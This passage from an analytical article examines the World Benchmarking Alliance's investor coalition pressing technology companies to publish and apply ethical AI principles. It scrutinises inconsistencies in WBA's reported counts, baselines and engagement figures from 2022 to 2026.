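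WBA's experience with another coalition gives this argument some support. In 2023 it tried to organise one on regenerative agriculture, a loose term for farming methods that restore soil and ecosystems. Companies, academics and campaigners could not agree on what the term meant, so the coalition had no clear request to make and investors stayed away. In its 2025 review, WBA concluded that coalitions should "start small". But one failure is weak evidence, and WBA also blamed a lack of resources.

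The objection is that the coalition was asking for the easiest part, since a company can publish principles instead of changing what it does. Isedua Oribhabor of Access Now had already complained that principles carry little weight when each company writes its own. Brent Mittelstadt, a data ethicist at Oxford, argued more broadly in 2019 that principles work reasonably well in medicine because doctors share a duty to their patients, long-established professional norms, tested methods for turning principles into practice, and legal accountability when they fail. He argued that AI developers had little of this, so agreement on high-level principles might hide the lack of anything binding behind them.

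WBA replies that principles are a starting point for more specific disclosures about how a company applies them. It also argued in its 2023 report that principles have value on their own, as evidence of structured thinking about AI "beyond maximizing profit at all costs". The second claim is weak, because a company can copy a competitor's principles without doing any such thinking. The first is more convincing, since shareholders who already have a meeting with a company can ask for more disclosure at the next one.

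The coalition could also have asked for more at the outset. Candriam, an asset manager and coalition member, was already working with 20 other investors on facial recognition. They had identified four problems for companies to address: racial and gender bias, doubtful accuracy, privacy and misuse. In April 2022 HSBC Asset Management, another member, had published detailed expectations for AI in managing staff, including evidence that a company's suppliers built privacy protection into their systems. Both efforts were narrow, and neither would have given 130 companies as different as chipmakers and social networks one standard to meet. But they show that investors could ask about specific harms in 2022, and that WBA chose to cover a wide range of companies rather than make more detailed requests.

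For the campaign's first 17 months, a company could satisfy the formal request by publishing a single document. From February 2024, the investors also asked about oversight of AI and about AI's place in human rights impact assessments. Jan Rydzak, who took over WBA's technology work, said in ESG Investor's *WBA Sharpens Ethical AI Focus* that companies would now have to show evidence of how they applied their principles.

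## What the coalition's first results show

In September 2023, a year after the launch, the World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA) published a progress report showing that 52 of the 200 companies in its benchmark (26%) had public AI principles. According to WBA, 19 of the 52 had announced their first principles since the launch, and coalition members had contacted all 19. The dates in WBA's own table of companies don't support this claim, although they are consistent with a smaller effect.

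The count relates to the coalition's aim of improving companies' commitments. For its other two aims, awareness and understanding, WBA mostly reported activities. For example, the civil society members made a joint submission on the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital technology, and helped write a policy brief on AI governance for India's presidency of the G20.

### Which companies answered the investors

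Investors approached 44 of the 150 companies in the 2021 benchmark, concentrating on those without AI principles. In its report on the results, WBA says 28 responded and 11 either stayed silent or declined to talk, which leaves five unaccounted for. Elsewhere in the report, it puts the number approached at 41, which leaves two. Both figures appear in each of the two versions WBA has posted. The response rate is 64% using the first figure and 68% using the second, so the discrepancy makes little practical difference. WBA's later publications use 44.

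Both rates are far above the 5% of companies that had replied to WBA's own letters by the launch. The investors had more time to get replies, and a company has more reason to answer its shareholders than to answer a non-profit. But a response could be slight, since in later data WBA counts a company as responsive even if it only acknowledged the investors' message.

Several of the companies that refused argued that the risks of AI were "not material" to their business or did not apply to it. WBA heard this most often from media and communications firms that build equipment for internet and television access. WBA pointed out that such companies advertise their use of AI in recommendations, voice control and chatbots.

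The disagreement is partly about what "material" means. In the financial sense, a risk is material if it could affect a company's profits. Under double materiality, a company also has to consider its effects on people and the environment. A cable company might be right that a biased recommendation system would barely affect its profits, even if the system harms some of its customers. This complicates the investors' case, because their 2022 statement relied partly on the threat to companies' reputation and revenue.

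Companies that did talk often left basic questions unanswered. Several described board committees responsible for AI, but investors could rarely find out which teams below the board wrote the policies or how those teams could raise a concern. Few companies thought it was their job to check how customers used the AI models they sold. One large cloud company said it avoided "controversial" uses such as biometrics, yet it was buying AI businesses and adding AI to its products. Because it had published no principles, outsiders could not tell what it considered controversial.

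A company could be left out of the 52 and still be working on responsible AI. Spotify had published a large body of research on the subject, as well as lessons from an assessment of its own algorithms, but it was not counted because it kept its algorithmic policy private.

### Why the baseline changed from 20 to 33

In the 2023 report WBA repeated its original figure of 20 companies out of 150, but measured progress from a baseline of 33. It described the 33 in one place as the result of the 2021 benchmark and in another as the position when the coalition launched in 2022. The sums work only with the higher figure:

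33 + 14 more companies = 47 of the original 150

47 + 5 newly assessed companies = 52 of 200

From a baseline of 20, the same 14 companies would bring the original group's total to only 34. WBA does not explain the other 13, and it used the baseline of 33 again in its 2025 progress report.

Another WBA figure suggests that its actual count for the 2021 edition was 20. *Stakeholders can influence company behaviour*, a WBA finding from the 2023 benchmark, followed the first 100 companies from one edition to the next. The number with principles rose from 14 in 2020 to 15 in 2021, so the share in this group rose while the overall share fell. If the total for 2021 was 20, five of the 50 companies added that year had principles, or 10%. If it was 33, 18 of them did, or 36%. It would be strange for the share among the added companies to be more than twice the share among the companies WBA had chosen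 first.

The 33 looks more like a later recount. WBA's 2023 table gives the year in which each of the 52 companies adopted its principles:

| Year adopted | Original 150 companies | Newly assessed companies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 or earlier | 21 | 0 | 21 |
| 2021 | 10 | 4 | 14 |
| 2022 | 11 | 1 | 12 |
| 2023, to 5 September | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| **All years** | **47** | **5** | **52** |

By the end of 2020, 21 companies had principles, close to the 20 that WBA announced based mostly on 2020 data. By the end of 2021 the original group had 31, two short of WBA's higher baseline of 33. That baseline therefore probably describes early 2022, when the campaign was starting. If so, WBA was wrong to attribute it to the 2021 benchmark. But using the higher baseline reduced the increase WBA reported. Measured from 20, it could have reported 27 new companies in the original group instead of 14.

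A change of definition may also have contributed. WBA described the 20 companies as having disclosed a commitment to abide by ethical AI principles, which is a stricter requirement than having principles on a website.

### How many companies published after the launch

The table lists only 17 of the 52 companies as adopting their principles in 2022 or 2023, too few for 19 announcements after the launch in late September 2022. WBA reached 19 by including the five companies newly assessed in the benchmark, but four of these (Capgemini, HPE, Juniper Networks and NXP) had adopted their principles in 2021. The fifth, Panasonic, adopted its principles in 2022.

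Without those four, at most 15 of the 19 could have announced principles after the launch. The number may be lower, because some companies with a 2022 date may have published in the nine months before the launch. Baidu, Infineon, KPN, Palantir and Twilio adopted principles in 2023, clearly after the launch. WBA says that Cisco, SoftBank and Spark, which all took part in the launch, also published afterwards, which brings the number of reasonably certain cases to eight. The table isn't conclusive, since a company could have adopted principles internally in 2021 and published them much later.

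The claim that coalition members had contacted all 19 has a similar problem. The investors drew their 44 companies from the original 150, which did not include the five newcomers. In its 2025 progress report, the World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA) listed every company that investors had tried to engage since 2022. Of the 16 companies in the original group that adopted principles in 2022 or 2023, 11 are on the list. Cisco, Dell, Naspers, Xiaomi and Yandex are missing, as are all the newcomers except Capgemini. The list may be incomplete, and some of the missing companies may have received one of WBA's letters. But WBA also says there that 19 of the 44 companies targeted published their first principles. At most 14 of the 44, about a third, could have done so.

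### What the coalition can take credit for

WBA's best evidence comes from comparing how many companies had published ethical AI principles at different times. Among the first 100 companies, only Adobe was added to the count between the 2020 and 2021 editions. By March 2023 another 14 had been added, or 15 according to the 2025 report. WBA at first cautiously described this progress as "coinciding" with the investors' work. In 2025 it wrote of "a clear and consistent correlation" between the companies chosen for dialogue and those publishing principles.

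The adoption dates weaken that comparison. More of the 52 companies adopted principles in 2021 than in 2022, and the investors did not publish their first statement until April 2022. The table lists 2021 as the adoption date for Facebook's parent Meta, Nvidia and Tencent. None of them was counted as having principles in the 2020 edition, or in the 2021 edition if Adobe was the only addition. WBA therefore seems to have recorded their principles later, during the campaign. Because the benchmark relied on old data, it made adoption look slower than it was in 2021 and faster than it was in the following period.

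Companies also had other reasons to publish. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, two months after the coalition's launch, and dozens of technology companies rushed to add similar tools to their products. The European Parliament adopted its negotiating position on the EU's AI Act in June 2023, and China introduced rules for generative AI the same year. Principles adopted in 2021 came before ChatGPT, but the European Commission had proposed the AI Act that April, so companies already knew that regulation was likely.

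A better test would compare the companies that investors approached with similar companies they did not approach. WBA has not separated the first 44 companies from those approached later, and the investors did not choose the 44 at random. The investors had reason to pick large companies in which they held shares, and such companies may have been more likely to publish anyway. WBA had also written to all 130 companies without a commitment, so there was no comparison group that nobody had contacted.

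WBA highlights Cisco, SoftBank and Spark as individual cases. The order of events is consistent with the coalition having influenced them, but a company willing to take part in a launch on AI ethics may already have been drafting its principles. WBA's 2025 list leaves out Cisco and marks SoftBank as never having responded to the investors. Spark did respond, and has since described how it uses its principles. Employees in its generative AI pilots must review the principles before they get access to the tools, and a central team applies them when it develops AI in-house.

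WBA also reports that some companies privately confirmed that investor pressure had prompted or accelerated their decision to publish. This is the most direct evidence of an effect, though WBA does not name the companies, and companies have some incentive to flatter their shareholders. Given these confirmations and the dates, the coalition probably sped up publication at a handful of companies. The most plausible candidates are Baidu, Infineon, KPN, Palantir and Spark, which published after the launch and responded to investors before the end of 2025.

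### The gap between principles and practice

The 2023 report found, however, that only eight of the 52 companies explained how they put their principles into practice, and six disclosed that they assessed the effect of their AI on human rights. Only Deutsche Telekom, Microsoft and Telefónica met all of WBA's draft criteria.

Only 24 of the 52 clearly committed to following their principles. The investors had asked companies to disclose a commitment to abide by principles, so more than half of the 52 did not meet the request as worded. If WBA applied the same test to the 20 companies in 2021, the number meeting it had barely changed, even though the benchmark had grown from 150 companies to 200.

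Spark appears to be among the 24, while Cisco and SoftBank do not. The headings in WBA's table seem to be off by one column, because its totals match the text only if each column is read under the heading to its left. Without this correction, a reader would conclude that 19 companies explained how they applied their principles, when 19 is the number with an AI ethics committee.

WBA repeated the exercise a year later in World Benchmarking Alliance's *New data on ethical AI to ring in the Global Digital Compact* (2024), and published results from the full benchmark in January 2026 in World Benchmarking Alliance's *Tech sector progress on AI accountability threatens to stall*:

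| Companies out of 200 | September 2023 | September 2024 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish AI principles | 52 | 71 | 77 |
| Include human rights in them | 31 | 38 | 41 |
| Have a committee overseeing ethical AI | 19 | 41 | not comparable |
| Explain how they apply their principles | 8 | 29 | not comparable |
| Assess AI's impact on human rights | 6 | 16 | 0 |

Disclosure about practice grew quickly between 2023 and 2024, from a low base. The number of companies credited with impact assessments fell from 16 to none after WBA tightened its criteria, so the drop does not mean that 16 companies stopped doing them. WBA now looked for comprehensive assessments of the AI systems a company develops, buys or uses. Companies that claimed to do assessments rarely disclosed which groups of people and AI functions they had examined, or what they had found. Only Microsoft came close to meeting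 the new criteria, with a study of technology licensed to law enforcement agencies. It commissioned the study after some shareholders raised concerns about human rights abuses by government customers, which suggests that investors can get more than a statement of principles when they ask about a specific harm.

### Wider requests and a separate indicator

The investors responded to the gap by asking for more. In World Benchmarking Alliance's *2024 Investor statement on Ethical AI* (2024), published that February, they used the name Collective Impact Coalition for Ethical AI and asked companies to disclose four things:

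- principles for the AI they develop, use or buy
- strong oversight of AI throughout its development and use
- the specific tools and programmes that put the principles into practice, including for individual products
- impact assessments, with an emphasis on human rights and high-risk uses

The investors also planned to extend their work to all 200 companies in the benchmark. The statement puts their combined assets at over $8.5 trillion, while the World Benchmarking Alliance's press release, *WBA, investors and civil society call on tech companies for more ambitious* (2024), puts them at $7.59 trillion. Candriam brought its separate campaign on facial recognition into the coalition at the same time.

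WBA also changed its scoring. In the 2023 benchmark, AI ethics was still part of the indicator on inclusive and ethical research, where a company earned 0.25 of the 2 points for a public AI framework and another 0.25 if the framework referred to human rights. WBA then proposed a separate indicator for ethical AI, with eight elements worth 0.25 points each. Four concerned the principles themselves: whether they were public, whether the company committed to them, whether it had written them, and whether they stood in a separate document. A fifth was whether they mentioned human rights. A company could therefore earn 1.25 of the 2 points with a well-written document alone. The other three elements covered committees, implementation and impact assessments.

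WBA used this draft for its 2023 and 2024 counts. It revised the benchmark's indicators in its *Digital Inclusion Benchmark Methodology* (2024) and made the AI criteria stricter for the 2026 edition. For example, under the research guidance on Wikirate, principles that mention only human well-being or values no longer count as covering human rights. They must refer to human rights explicitly or draw on international human rights law or the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights.

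### The latest figures

The 77 companies with principles in January 2026 make up 38% of the benchmark. WBA said that nine companies reported principles for the first time in 2025, compared with 19 in 2024, and warned that progress was slowing. Adding nine to the 71 companies counted in September 2024 gives 80, so at least three must have dropped out of the count. The stricter rules are a likely reason, because WBA now requires a company to write its own principles, and five of the 71 had only endorsed someone else's. The rise from 71 to 77 probably understates the growth a little, but growth does appear to have slowed.

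It is unclear from the nine new companies how much the investors contribute. HCL, Logitech, ServiceNow and Tele2 had responded to the investors. Analog Devices and MTN had not, though a company can act on a letter without answering it. Digital Realty Trust, Kyocera and the Emirati telecommunications group e& are not on WBA's list of companies approached.

The World Benchmarking Alliance's *Digital Inclusion Benchmark* shows that 24 of the 200 companies (12%) met expectations on governance in 2026. Few said who oversees AI risks or how they apply their principles from an AI system's design to its use. Major chip companies such as TSMC, ASML and SK Hynix still had no public AI principles, and neither did Oracle, Uber or Spotify.

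By November 2025 the coalition had grown to 64 investors, with $11.3 trillion under management, and 14 civil society groups. Investors had approached 76 companies since 2022, well short of the 200 they had planned to reach. Fifty-two of the 76 companies had responded in some way, and 31 had agreed to an online meeting.

The largest companies have been the hardest to reach. Of the world's five biggest technology companies, by either revenue or market value, only Microsoft was actively engaging with the investors in late 2025. Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Nvidia were not. Alphabet, Meta and Nvidia had published AI principles years earlier, so the original request would have gained little from them. The questions that matter for these companies are about oversight and impact assessments, and the investors have had little success in getting answers. WBA now suggests stronger measures, such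 as shareholder resolutions, direct talks with boards and publicly naming companies that do not respond. Its 2025 list was a step towards naming them.

The coalition was still active in July 2026, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *AI governance at a crossroads* (2026). WBA is now moving its work on responsible AI into its new general assessment of companies, where it will fall mainly under social issues. It is not yet clear whether WBA will keep counting the companies with AI principles in a way that allows comparison with earlier years.
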